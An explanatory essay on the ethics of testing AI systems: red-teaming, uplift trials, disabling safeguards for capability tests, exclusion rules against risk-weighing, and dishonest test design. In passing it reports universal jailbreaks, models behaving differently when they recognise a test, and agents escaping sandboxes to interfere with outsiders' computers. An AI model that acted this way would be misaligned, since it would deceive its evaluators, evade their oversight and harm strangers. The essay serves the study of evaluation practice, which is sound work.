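# Ethical limits on how AI systems are tested, and how evaluators choose and justify their methods

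## How AI systems are tested and who can be hurt

Companies that build AI systems test them before and after release. Government institutes, hired firms and university researchers also test them. Most of this testing poses little danger. Some is riskier, because a tester who wants to know whether a system can break into computers, mislead people or help someone make a weapon has to get it to do something fairly close to that. The ethics of AI testing concerns which methods a tester may use and how to choose among the permitted ones.

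An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, and the evaluator is whoever designs or runs it. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 125 papers, defines evaluation as measuring and anticipating a system's behaviour and its effects on society in order to inform decisions about its use. Such decisions do depend on the results. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Many of the measures in such frameworks are if-then commitments. For instance, if a test shows that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer must tighten security and monitor use.

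Red-teaming is testing in which people or AI systems act as adversaries to find failures. The name comes from US military exercises, which by the 1960s had a "red team" playing the Soviet Union against an American "blue team", and computer security later adopted the term. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises on AI models and found no agreement on what the term covers. Some developers ran one round and others several. Some looked for a specific danger and others for anything "harmful", and examples of the bad behaviour became public in only half the cases. The attackers were hand-picked experts, crowds recruited online or at an event, or language models. A crowd can include almost anyone. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise open to every adult resident of the US, which the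 nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran with the US standards institute NIST in autumn 2024. It enrolled 457 people, whose tasks included getting a meal planner to give harmful advice about food.

### The kinds of test

In expert probing, a specialist spends time in open-ended conversation with a model. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of early work by the British government's AI testing institute, describes two approaches. The expert may work through the known steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, or may start from a broad aim ("make a lot of money") and see how far the model gets. Expert probing gives depth but takes a lot of labour, and the experts usually try each scenario only once. The findings also depend on who does the probing. Feffer and colleagues report that crowds working under time pressure kept returning to whatever was easy to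 attack. A red team's failure to find problems is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

Automated attack uses a program, often another AI model, that can try far more attacks than any person could. Developers publish an account of test results, called a system card, with a model. In the system card for its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported spending over 700,000 hours of chip time, or about eighty years on a single chip, searching for universal jailbreaks. These are inputs that get round a model's safeguards for many different requests. Human experts and external testers also worked on the models.

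A capability test measures how skilled a model is, apart from its safeguards. In the simplest tests, the model answers a set of questions and a second model marks the answers against an expert's scoring guide. In more elaborate ones, the model works as an agent, using tools to carry out a task of many steps. UK AISI makes heavy use of "capture the flag" tasks, in which the agent has to find something hidden in a target computer system. Such tests are quick and scale well, but the institute warns against drawing strong claims from them alone because they do not mirror real use. Since an agent can take actions as well as answer questions, evaluators put it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from other systems.

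An uplift trial compares how well people do a risky kind of task with and without AI help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that participants are assigned to the groups at random so that a difference between the groups reflects the AI and not the sort of person who chooses to use it. The same paper documents that organisations use "uplift" to mean different things. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance, the UK institute means help to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the word for improvement from one model version to the next.

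Two trials from February 2026 suggest that the choice of task can greatly affect the result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested novices on hands-on laboratory work, giving one group AI and the other only the internet. Four of 77 people in the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of 76 in the other. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used only computer-based tasks and found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. The trials differed in many other ways, so the contrast cannot prove that realism made the difference, but it is a good reason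 to distrust conclusions that rest on the more convenient computer-based test.

A field test takes place where people use the system. Burden and colleagues give the examples of a self-driving vehicle on public roads and a study of whether a language model makes workers more productive. They add that evaluators use designed tasks instead, such as a test circuit or a simulation, when a real-world test would be difficult, unsafe or unethical. Researchers can ask the workers in a productivity study for consent, but a road test also involves other drivers who have not given it.

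### Why evaluators switch safeguards off

Safeguards are the filters and monitoring that a developer puts around a model to block misuse. Developers usually also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Both interfere with capability tests, because a model that declines to answer a question about toxins scores zero even if it could have answered correctly. UK AISI therefore wants developers to supply a "Helpful Only" version, without the trained refusals, alongside the version meant for release. It also wants to be able to turn the safeguards off and to train the model further on particular tasks.

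Before the public has a system, evaluators test it with its safeguards off to learn the most it can do when those safeguards fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into steps. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other people can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

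Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the helpful-only version fell well short of the skill needed to run a political or commercial influence campaign by itself, and that the fully trained version refused to try. Only the first finding would still hold if the model were jailbroken. OpenAI also tests safety and capabilities differently. According to *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, it measures everyday safety at the lowest reasoning effort, where most use happens, and capabilities at the highest, to get an upper bound. Models with fewer safeguards are also used outside testing. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Fable 5 with extra safeguards for general use and Mythos 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted for a small number of trusted partners.

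Evaluators also want test conditions close to those in which people would really use or misuse the system, because results from artificial tests often don't hold in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that scores before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. Models have also become better at telling a test from ordinary use, and they may behave differently when they recognise one, so an obvious test may miss the behaviour it was built to find. UK AISI tries to write prompts as the user it is worried about would write them, clumsily if that user is a beginner. It also concedes that testing directly for the capability to cause large-scale harm would itself be dangerous, and that evaluators may have to test a proxy instead and show that it is a fair one.

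A test is arguably most informative when it uses the strongest version of the system, with the fewest safeguards, in a setting as close as possible to real use. Those are also roughly the conditions under which a test is most likely to hurt someone.

### Harm from testing and from not testing

The people at risk stand in quite different relations to the test:

- Outsiders are people or organisations that a test affects without their having agreed to take part (research ethics calls them bystanders), and the harm comes when an agent gets out of its sandbox, or its operators point it at the wrong target, and it interferes with their computers, as happened in incidents that came to light in 2026.
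- Participants, such as the volunteers in an uplift trial, can come to harm by believing what a system tells them or by acting on it.
- Testers may spend their working days provoking and reading disturbing material.
- Later users suffer when a weak test passes a faulty system and they rely on it.
- The public is at risk when a test draws out dangerous knowledge, or produces a more dangerous version of the model, and either one leaks.

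*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports that the AI gave volunteers false statements about the laboratory's equipment, which caused "substantial confusion". The paper treats this as a lesson in study design and reports no injury from it, but false instructions about equipment could clearly injure a participant. UK AISI acknowledges that evaluators' own work might produce systems riskier than the ones they received. To guard against leaks, it restricts access to sensitive material to staff who need it.

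Skipping a test can also hurt people, though the harm is harder to see. During 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Without the tests, they would have had much less reason to add safeguards. A dangerous capability that nobody tests for is released with the product, and any resulting deaths are not recorded as research injuries. This argument supports a risky test only if a safer one would miss the danger and somebody will act on the result.

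### The vocabulary of research ethics

Medicine faced the problem of harmful testing before AI did. *The Nuremberg Code* (1947) came out of the trial of physicians and scientists who had experimented on prisoners in Nazi concentration camps, and it lists ten conditions for a permissible experiment on human beings. The first is consent, which is described as "absolutely essential". The person must have legal capacity, be free from force, fraud and deceit, and know the experiment's nature, duration, purpose, methods and foreseeable hazards. Whoever runs the experiment is personally responsible for the quality of that consent. The results must also be "unprocurable by other methods or means of study", and the risk must never exceed what the humanitarian importance of the problem warrants. The subject may leave, and the scientist must be ready to stop the experiment. Another condition nearly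 prohibits any experiment where there is prior reason to expect death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps" where the experimenting physicians are subjects themselves. Some of the ten conditions are prohibitions and others require weighing risks against benefits, but the Code has no general rule for deciding which kind a new case needs.

Rules for research on human subjects can conflict and be hard to interpret, so a US national commission, created by Congress in 1974, set out three underlying principles in *The Belmont Report* (1979). The first, respect for persons, requires informed consent, which depends on information, comprehension and voluntariness. Researchers may withhold information from participants only if the study truly needs it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan to inform participants afterwards. The second, beneficence, is the duty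 to avoid harm and do good, and it requires researchers to compare risks with benefits. The commissioners acknowledged that "balancing" the two is a metaphor and that numbers are rarely available, but they still wanted a systematic comparison with the alternatives, beginning with whether the study needs human subjects at all. They also recognized that avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful, which may itself put people at risk. They ruled out brutal or inhumane treatment, whatever the benefit.

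Justice, the third principle, is about who bears the risk and who benefits. The commission had in mind the Tuskegee study, in which researchers kept effective treatment from poor black men with syphilis to avoid interrupting their observations. *The Belmont Report* bars researchers from choosing subjects for being easy to reach or manipulate. A developer that sent its worst material to its lowest-paid contract workers would face the same objection.

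Both texts protect research subjects, the people on whom somebody experiments, but there may be no subject when an agent breaks into a stranger's server. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich and Kenneally, 2012), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, extended the Belmont principles to computer research and applied them whenever the research could harm humans, even if it has no human subjects. Respect for persons therefore extends to people "who are not targets of research yet are impacted". Researchers must begin by listing everyone with a stake, including users, network owners, the police, society at large, and even criminals, because they read published results.

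Dittrich and Kenneally also added a fourth principle, respect for law and public interest. Researchers should find out which laws and contracts apply, be open about their methods and results, and take responsibility for their actions. An ethics board can waive consent when, for example, a study concerns hundreds of thousands of hijacked home computers whose owners nobody can trace. Even with a waiver, the researcher may still be liable under privacy or trespass law.

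One of Dittrich and Kenneally's examples is close to AI testing. A researcher studies live malicious software on their own machines, and it may infect other people's computers despite several layers of protection. Dittrich and Kenneally would not forbid this. They would have the board weigh the danger against the knowledge gained and against the risks users ordinarily face, and they advise researchers to prepare a list of people to notify if something goes wrong. The comparison with ordinary risks is probably the weakest part, because the fact that strangers' computers already get infected is a poor reason to risk infecting them again.

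An evaluator must decide which test methods are permissible and which of those is best. These texts mostly address the first question, through consent, law and a few outright limits, and give much less attention to the second. If two permitted tests would provide the same information, the evaluator should choose the less risky one, but this is seldom the case.

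## Whether ethics can exclude a test and leave the remaining choice to other reasons

An evaluator can first list every feasible method and remove the ones that are ethically impermissible. They can then choose among the rest for other reasons, such as how much they would learn from each test, what it would cost and how long it would take.

An exclusion rule is an ethical rule that removes a method from consideration however informative it would be. The evaluator first removes every feasible method that breaks an exclusion rule, then picks the one with the highest overall score from those that remain. The score combines cost and speed with epistemic values, the qualities that make research a better guide to the truth, such as accuracy and validity. No score can bring back an excluded method, and if no methods remain, the evaluator doesn't run the test.

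The strict form of the view adds that V contains no ethical terms. If that were true, an ethics board could handle the exclusions and engineers could handle the rest, and neither would need to understand much of the other's work. Most of the view's problems come from this added claim.

### Where the view comes from

The two steps are already present in the value-free ideal, which holds that social and ethical values should play no part in judging what the evidence shows. The ideal still lets ethics decide which projects scientists take up and which methods are acceptable. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Values in Science* (2016), traces its modern form to a debate in the 1950s. C. West Churchman and Richard Rudner argued that scientists need ethical values to decide how much evidence is enough. Isaac Levi replied that shared "canons of inference", such as simplicity and explanatory power,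 were sufficient for that decision. Matthew Brown's *For Values in Science* reviews recent defences of the ideal and rejects them, but reports wide agreement that ethics must limit methods, for example to protect human subjects or the environment.

Hugh Lacey's *Values and the Conduct of Science* (*Principia*, 1999) describes an "ethical restraints" principle, which requires experiments to respect the human rights of their subjects and meet public standards for health, safety and environmental protection. If that leaves no acceptable way to test a theory, scientists have to withhold judgement on it, at least until somebody devises an acceptable test. Lacey adds that science alone cannot determine what counts as ethical.

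Lacey's remarks on animal experiments show that even the philosopher who named the principle thought ethical reasons still count once a method is permissible. Lacey rules out using animals in market-driven tests of new cosmetics or to "improve" biological weapons. Within permitted research, Lacey holds that scientists should still use as few animals as they can, avoid suffering where possible and keep the animals in decent conditions. The aim is a "proper balance" between two genuine values.

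Douglas distinguishes two roles for values. A value has a direct role when it is itself a reason for a choice, as when a scientist refuses to use a method because it would cause primates extreme suffering. It has an indirect role when it helps a scientist decide whether the evidence is sufficient, given the harm a mistake would do. Lewens (2025), in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*, sets out Douglas's position as a table in which only one combination is forbidden. Values may not play a direct role when scientists interpret data and judge hypotheses, because wanting a conclusion to be true is not evidence for it. Both roles are legitimate when scientists choose topics and methods or decide what to publish.

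An exclusion rule gives a value a direct role in the choice of method, which Douglas allows. Her clearest example is the rule against rounding people up and experimenting on them without their consent, which applies regardless of the amount of harm, even if the experiment would do them good. *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* argues that such limits show that society does not put the search for truth above everything else. Budget decisions, such as the cancellation of the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, show this too.

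Daniel Steel and Kyle Powys Whyte come closest to stating the two-step view outright. Steel had earlier proposed that non-epistemic values (such as ethical, political or commercial ones) have a bad influence on scientific inference exactly when they obstruct the attainment of truth. If this standard applied to research design, ethical objections to a cruel but informative experiment would count as a bad influence, because refusing to run it also obstructs the attainment of truth. Hicks (2014) explains in *A New Direction for Science and Values* that the later version is weaker so that it can deal with unethical designs. Steel and Whyte's *Environmental Justice, Values, and Scientific Expertise* (2012) says that non-epistemic values should not conflict with epistemic ones in research that is "practically feasible and ethically permissible". This rules out unethical designs. Among the rest,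 epistemic values have priority and other values may only break ties. This is stricter than the two-step view, which lets an evaluator give up a little accuracy to save a lot of money.

### Four designs for one test

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an AI agent can break into computer networks, and has four possible test designs. Each has two invented figures: a score out of 100 for how much the evaluator would learn, and an estimated chance of seriously harming outsiders.

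| Design | Information | Chance of serious harm to outsiders | Information minus 5 points per percentage point of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed network | 60 | 0.01% | 59.95 |
| Limited internet access | 75 | 0.1% | 74.5 |
| Open internet with live monitoring | 90 | 2% | 80 |
| Open internet, unmonitored | 92 | 8% | 52 |

An evaluator who excludes every test with more than a 0.5% chance of harm rules out both open-internet designs and picks limited access, which scores 75 against 60. If the evaluator instead weighs harm against information, deducting 5 points for each percentage point of risk, they pick the open internet with live monitoring.

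A weight of 5 treats a perfect test as worth a one-in-five chance of seriously harming a stranger, which is less cautious than it may sound. If the weight is w, limited access scores 75 − 0.1w and the monitored design scores 90 − 2w. The two are equal when w is 15 ÷ 1.9, or about 7.9. Above that, the weighing evaluator also picks limited access, until w reaches about 167 and the sealed network scores highest. Between those two values, nobody could tell from this choice alone which rule the evaluator was using.

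The rules are still different. With a weight of 10, limited access scores 74 and the monitored design scores 70. If an engineer improves the monitored design so that its information score rises from 90 to 95 while its risk stays at 2%, its total rises to 75 and the weighing evaluator switches to it. The excluding evaluator would reject it at any score. They disagree about whether more information can ever justify a greater risk to people who never agreed to bear it.

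*Managing Values in Science* (Winsberg 2024) probably gives the best philosophical support for weighing. Winsberg takes the values in science to be the utilities of decision theory, which are numerically weighted preferences over outcomes. An adviser learns very little from hearing that you care about safety until you say how much you care about it compared with other things. Winsberg imagines advising someone on whether to cross the road in front of a truck, with two brands of speed detector to choose from, one of which gives higher readings. "Err on the side of my safety" settles which detector to use only if the person wants safety no matter what they must give up for it, and Winsberg thinks this is the rarest sort of case.

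An exclusion rule expresses a preference of that rare sort. But Winsberg also says that decision theory does not address which preferences are morally permissible, so the argument cannot show that evaluators may trade outsiders' safety for other benefits. It does make it fair to ask the evaluator who excludes the test why the limit is 0.5%.

### Where to put the cut-off

Risk comes in degrees, and nothing of moral importance changes between 0.49% and 0.51%, so a cut-off between them can look odd. Suppose we add two more designs to the table, one scoring 76 with a 0.49% chance of harm and the other scoring 99 with a 0.51% chance. The excluding evaluator picks the first, giving up 23 points of information to avoid an extra 0.02 percentage points of risk. That makes sense only if each percentage point of risk matters more than 1,150 points of information. But the same evaluator has also passed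 over limited internet access, accepting nearly five times the risk to gain one point of information, which makes sense only if a percentage point of risk matters less than about 2.6 points of information. The two choices therefore can't be explained by a single attitude to harming outsiders.

A defender of exclusion can point out that some exclusion rules don't need a cut-off. The rule against experimenting on people without their consent, for example, still applies when the experiment is made slightly safer. Where a rule does need a cut-off, its exact value often makes no difference. With the original four designs, any cut-off from 0.1% to just under 2% leads to limited internet access. The weighing evaluator also has to choose a number, and in this example the answer changes at 7.9.

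A cut-off also has the practical advantage that people can set it before they know how exciting a particular test looks. Winsberg stresses that it is nearly impossible in practice to separate beliefs from preferences, even one's own. An evaluator who badly wants to run the monitored test may sincerely score it at 95 when a disinterested colleague would say 90. That optimism changes the decision under a weight of 10, but not under a cut-off. The evaluator could instead be optimistic about the harm and estimate it at 0.4%, so somebody else should probably make that estimate.

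None of this excuses the evaluator who took almost five times the risk for one extra point. The evaluator made that choice because harm below the cut-off counted for nothing. The obvious remedy is to count that harm when choosing among the permitted designs, but doing so already gives up the strict form of the view, in which ethics only excludes tests and other reasons decide among the rest.

The estimate of harm is uncertain. Lewens notes that the indirect role of values extends to ethical decisions about methods. A scientist may think it is probably acceptable to use a certain animal in pain research and still hold back, because being wrong would be so grave. An evaluator whose best guess of the risk is 0.4%, but who could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, is in a similar position. The worse it would be to be wrong, the stronger the evidence they need that the risk is below the cut-off.

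A cut-off for each test also doesn't account for how many tests are run. If an evaluator ran 700 independent tests, each with a 0.1% chance of serious harm, the chance of seriously harming somebody would be about 50%, even though each test would pass. The cut-off should therefore apply to a whole programme of testing, such as a year's work. Otherwise an evaluator could get any amount of risk approved by spreading it across enough tests.

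### Choosing a method also chooses its mistakes

Inductive risk is the chance that a conclusion is wrong, together with the harm the error would do. Douglas argues that it arises whenever a scientist chooses a method, because different methods tend to produce different errors. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to miss very few heart attacks. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In research, epidemiologists often rely on death certificates to find out what their subjects died of, because other data are hard to get or very expensive. Researchers who do this accept the certificates' errors, which are particularly common for some diseases, such as soft-tissue sarcoma.

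The same problem can arise with two AI tests that are both clearly permissible. Suppose 100 models are dangerous and 100 are harmless. A quick test misses 20 of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 8 of the harmless ones, for 28 errors in total. A longer test, which gives the models more time and more hints, misses only 10 dangerous models but wrongly flags 20 harmless ones, for 30 errors in total. An evaluator who cares only about accuracy will pick the quick test. But if missing a dangerous model is five times as bad as a false alarm, the weighted errors total 108 for the quick test and 70 for the longer one. The longer test is better whenever a miss is more than 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. Treating the two kinds of error as equally bad is also an ethical judgement, and it looks like a poor one here.

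Brown sets out the general argument from inductive risk. Scientists have the same moral responsibilities as everybody else, so they ought to consider the predictable consequences of their own mistakes. When some of those consequences fall outside science, as harm to health does, weighing them requires ethical values. The argument covers only errors whose effects people can foresee, but these include errors in a test that helps decide whether a company releases a product.

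The usual response is that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decision to someone else. An evaluator could say that a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous and let the developer or a regulator decide what to do. Brown replies that the probability may also be wrong, and that this error would have consequences too. He adds that scientists make too many smaller judgements along the way to hand them all over, and that a heavily hedged result may be of little use to the people who need it. The point about smaller judgements seems the strongest for AI tests, because by the time a regulator sees the 30%, the evaluator has already picked the tasks, written the prompts, and decided how many attempts the model gets and what counts as success.

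Evaluators choosing among permitted methods would still have to make some ethical judgements even if an ethics board told them in advance how to weigh the possible errors. A defender of the strict view might suggest such a rule so that the evaluator only has to do the arithmetic, and it would help, since people can follow an instruction like "a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm". But Winsberg doubts that values can be "packaged for transfer" in this way, because different choices call for different comparisons. For example, people who modelled the spread of COVID-19 needed to know how much disease the public would accept to prevent a given amount of lost schooling, and being told that both mattered did not help them.

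The inductive risk of missing a capability that could kill many people doesn't necessarily justify running the test with the 2% risk, because testing isn't the only way to deal with uncertainty about a model. If no permitted test can show whether the model has the dangerous skill, the developer can restrict it as if it did, much as several developers did in 2025 after inconclusive tests. If the model turns out to be harmless, the burden of the restriction falls on the developer and its customers, whereas the 2% risk falls on strangers. This argument is weaker when the model's weights are already public, because nobody can restrict the copies.

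### Tests that cannot give an unwelcome answer

A test can be safe for everyone involved and still be dishonest. Douglas describes studies designed to look like open inquiries when their results are practically certain in advance. In one case, which she takes from the philosopher Torsten Wilholt, researchers who were supposed to find out whether certain synthetic substances act like oestrogen tested them on a strain of mouse known to be insensitive to oestrogen. Other researchers have used doses too small to have any effect, or run several trials and published only the successful ones. Douglas thinks ethical values may legitimately rule out methods, but she considers it an abuse of the authority of science to choose a method because it guarantees the result one wants.

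A developer could do the same with the four designs. Suppose its agent is mediocre in isolation but very good at finding and using things online. If the developer wants a reassuring result, it can choose the sealed network and truthfully say that it avoided the open internet for safety. The exclusion step doesn't prevent this, because the sealed network is the safest design. A strict exclusion rule can therefore give a company an excuse not to find out what its agent can do.

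One response is to forbid choices made for the wrong motive, but outsiders seldom know the motive. Hicks discusses a trial of the painkiller Vioxx in which eight people taking the drug had heart attacks or died suddenly of heart problems, compared with one person taking the comparison drug. The published article reported five heart attacks among the Vioxx patients. In emails, executives at Merck, the manufacturer, debated whether to record the cause of one of the deaths as a heart attack or as unknown. The company's conduct could be read as suppressing evidence to protect its profits, or as setting an extremely high standard of proof for anything that counted against the drug, which looks like the indirect role for values that Douglas permits. Hicks considers the conduct clearly illegitimate and objects that Douglas's distinction cannot show this without facts about people's reasoning that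 may never come out.

Elliott (2011) makes a similar complaint in *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*, finding at least three formulations of the distinction between direct and indirect roles in Douglas's work. Elliott concludes that the distinction may be useful as an ideal but has limited use for policing what scientists do. Douglas replies that people can look at patterns of argument without reading minds. A scientist who won't change their mind when new evidence arrives either has very extreme views about which errors matter or is using a preference in place of evidence. Either way, she says, other people have grounds not to rely on that scientist.

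Judging a test is easier than judging the tester. Steel and Whyte borrow the philosopher Deborah Mayo's principle that data are not good evidence for a claim if the procedure had very little chance of showing the claim to be false when it was false. They apply it to a study of race and exposure to pollution funded by the company Waste Management, and find that the study did not meet it. An AI evaluator can check for the same fault before relying on a test by trying it on an agent already known to have the skill being tested. If the test doesn't detect the skill in that agent, it can't show that another agent lacks it.

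The principle applies to claims, so the same test may be good evidence for one conclusion and useless for the opposite one. If an agent breaks into a sealed network without outside help, that is strong evidence that it is dangerous. If it fails, that may show only that the agent needed the internet. An evaluator who can't use a more realistic design may still run the sealed test, but must not report the agent's failure as evidence that it is safe.

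### Whether truth should come first

Some critics think Steel and Whyte are wrong to give epistemic values priority, even when choosing among permitted methods. In *Values in Science beyond Underdetermination and Inductive Risk* (2013), Brown calls it a mistake to give evidence automatic priority over values, and thinks scientists can avoid wishful thinking without doing so. Brown's reasons, as Varghese summarises them in *Epistemic Priority or Aims of Research?* (2022), are that evidence sometimes turns out to be bad, and that value judgements can rest on good reasons and stand up to testing, so it is unclear why they should always yield to evidence.

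Varghese's main example comes from Carl Cranor's work on toxic chemicals. Regulators can assess whether a chemical is toxic with a slow, more accurate method or a faster one that makes more mistakes. While they wait for the slow method, the public remains exposed to chemicals that nobody has assessed. If the aim is to reduce harm to society, the faster method is better, although a researcher writing for a scientific journal might well prefer the accurate one. Varghese concludes that the choice should depend on what the research is for.

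Steel answers that speed is an epistemic value too. On this account, speed and accuracy are competing epistemic values, neither outweighs the other, and concern for public health only breaks the tie. This saves the priority rule, but only by defining "epistemic" so broadly that the rule no longer excludes much.

Varghese also reports Steel's argument that if the aims of research can override epistemic standards, a political majority might adopt aims incompatible with honest science. This argument is harder to dismiss. Critics of epistemic priority have proposed that scientists be open about their aims, or that the aims have democratic support, but a majority can openly want a particular answer. Steel ultimately defends only a qualified priority for epistemic values.

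Hicks also objects that Steel and Whyte put all non-epistemic values into one category, so that a company's profits and its patients' health have the same standing. Most people would readily say that accuracy should come before profit, but they would find it much harder to put accuracy first if the less accurate procedure got a valuable drug to patients sooner. Hicks adds that telling a company to put truth first will not persuade it if it values truth only as a means to profit.

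This disagreement is much smaller if one separates choosing a test from interpreting its result. Varghese is right about the choice. If a developer must decide on a release in two weeks, a rough test that finishes in ten days is more useful than a precise one that takes three months (unless the developer can postpone the release, which is often better). The two-step view counts speed and cost from the start, so the objection applies to Steel and Whyte's ranking rather than to that view.

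The old worry about wishful thinking still applies when evaluators interpret the result, so even an evaluator who picked the rough test for good reasons must report it as rough. Lacey similarly holds that social values may help decide whether agricultural scientists study how to maximise a crop or how to give everyone in a region a good diet, but may not help decide which theory the resulting data support.

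Lewens thinks even this gives values too small a role. A careful ethical argument is not wishful thinking, and some scientific hypotheses mix facts with values, as Lewens tries to show with a case from conservation biology. Some AI tests involve such hypotheses. Whether a meal planner gives "harmful" advice depends partly on what ought to count as harm, which an evaluator can't settle by measurement. But once the evaluator has decided what counts as harm, how often the planner gives such advice is a question of fact, and hopes for the product are not evidence about the answer.

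### The version that survives

Ethical reasons still matter when an evaluator chooses among permitted methods, so the strict view that ethics only rules methods out is wrong. The evaluator first removes the impermissible methods, however much information they would provide or time and money they would save. The evaluator then chooses among the rest by considering everything relevant, including the harm each method might still do and the damage its likely mistakes would cause. Whichever method the evaluator chooses, the test supports a claim only if it could have shown that claim to be false.

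In the example, this means keeping the 0.5% cut-off and also subtracting points for the remaining risk of harm. If the evaluator subtracts more than 2.6 points for each percentage point of risk, they no longer accept nearly five times the risk for one extra point of information. Limited internet access still scores higher than the sealed network unless they subtract more than 167 points per percentage point. At that rate, they would give up a perfect test to avoid a 0.6% chance of harming someone.

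The cut-off still excludes the design that scored 99 with a 0.51% risk, which will look arbitrary as long as there is a cut-off. This is worth accepting because the outsiders at risk have not consented to the test, and the person who estimates how much it would teach is usually the one who wants to run it. If the outsiders had consented and someone with no stake in the test had done the scoring, a fixed cut-off would be much harder to justify over weighing the risk against what the test would teach.

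## Tests that are excluded whatever they would show

Four kinds of AI test could plausibly be ruled out entirely: attacking computers without their owners' consent, producing sexual images of children, making a real weapon or pathogen, and trying an untested system on people in crisis. The reasons against them differ, as do the conditions, if any, that could make each one acceptable.

### The four candidates

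An agent that breaks into a stranger's network interferes with that person's property and may interrupt a service that other people rely on. The owner's consent can remove much of the objection to such a test. Companies often pay people to attack their networks, so an evaluator who wants a realistic target can usually ask for permission. But owners can consent only for themselves, so a hospital that permits an attack on its live systems has not obtained its patients' consent.

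Nobody can give permission for sexual images of children. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt, in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, point out that, unlike other synthetic media, an abuse image does harm as soon as it exists, before anyone shares it. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) likewise treats generating a new image as revictimisation in itself. This harm is easiest to see when the image shows a real child. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such images, discovered a web page linking to models built to depict 128 named victims of abuse.

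When the child is invented, the argument depends more on indirect harm. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) warns that such images may normalise exploitation, desensitise viewers and make it easier to start offending. These are strong reasons against making the images for people to look at, but they apply less clearly to an image that a tester's software deletes immediately.

A finished pathogen would be the most direct proof that a model can help someone make one. But it would endanger anyone it reached after an accident or a theft, whatever the evaluator's purpose, and there would be far too many of them to ask for consent. The person who made it would also know how to do it again. The test would add little information, because safer biological tasks can show most of what a developer needs to know before restricting a model. The law is unclear, because the Biological Weapons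 Convention of 1972 allows biological agents for protective and other peaceful purposes, and an evaluator would presumably claim such a purpose.

Testing a chatbot on people who are suicidal is excluded, even though the conversations would be very informative, because the system's mistakes could harm them. Someone who is suicidal may act on an answer within minutes, before any researcher can step in, and may be in no state to judge the risks of a study. The exclusion can be temporary, since a trial supervised by clinicians may be justified, or even necessary, once simulated conversations have shown how the system behaves. Skipping the trial and releasing the product doesn't avoid the problem, because people in crisis will then use it without supervision.

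### Side constraints and thresholds

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known account of this kind of prohibition in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treats rights as side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing rights violations. If respect for rights were instead a goal of minimising total violations, we should violate one person's rights whenever that would prevent five similar violations.

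Suppose an evaluator could break into one clinic's network without permission and learn how to protect a hundred others. Someone who treats protecting rights as a goal would probably do it. A side constraint forbids it, because the other clinics' gain does nothing for the one that bears the loss. Nozick bases this on the idea that people lead separate lives, and no larger being both suffers the loss and enjoys the gain.

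Nozick declined to say whether a constraint still holds when violating it is the only way to avoid a catastrophe. According to threshold views, a constraint no longer holds once enough is at stake. Most people probably believe something like this, since few would refuse to break into a server to stop a nuclear launch. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander, in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), objected that any threshold, such as 1,000 lives, is arbitrary. The same objection applies to the 0.5% cut-off.

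For AI testing, a more practical worry is that evaluators can nearly always claim to have reached the threshold, because many of their tests concern disasters. Whether a test reaches it depends on how much the test would reduce the chance of the disaster. Suppose a model might contribute to an attack that kills 10,000 people, and a forbidden test would lower the probability of that attack by one in 100,000. The expected saving is 0.1 lives, far below a threshold of 1,000. It is even smaller if the developer could get most of that protection by restricting the model without running the test. A threshold high enough to be a real limit would therefore almost never permit an individual test.

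One can defend firm rules without accepting Nozick's theory. *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics* bases the right to consent on the utilitarian value of personal autonomy. A utilitarian could add that strangers will tolerate AI testing only if they can count on evaluators to leave them alone, and that evaluators who decide case by case will too often decide in their own favour. This defence is weaker than Nozick's because it depends on claims about trust and bias that could turn out to be false.

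### When a test only risks the harm

These theories are clearest when the evaluator knows that a test will do what they forbid, but more often the evaluator knows only that it might. *Does benefit justify research with children?* observes that moral philosophers have written much more about harming people than about exposing them to a risk of harm. The same problem arises in medical research, radioactive waste and transport safety. If the right not to be harmed included a right against every risk of harm, nobody would be allowed to drive a car, and even a test on a sealed network would be forbidden, since no seal is perfect.

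One solution is a probability limit, like the 0.5% cut-off in the earlier example. Nozick considered such limits and raised the possibility that they should be lower for worse harms. For example, an evaluator might accept a 1% chance of knocking a shop's website offline for an hour. If wiping the shop's records is a thousand times as bad, the limit for that harm would be one in 100,000.

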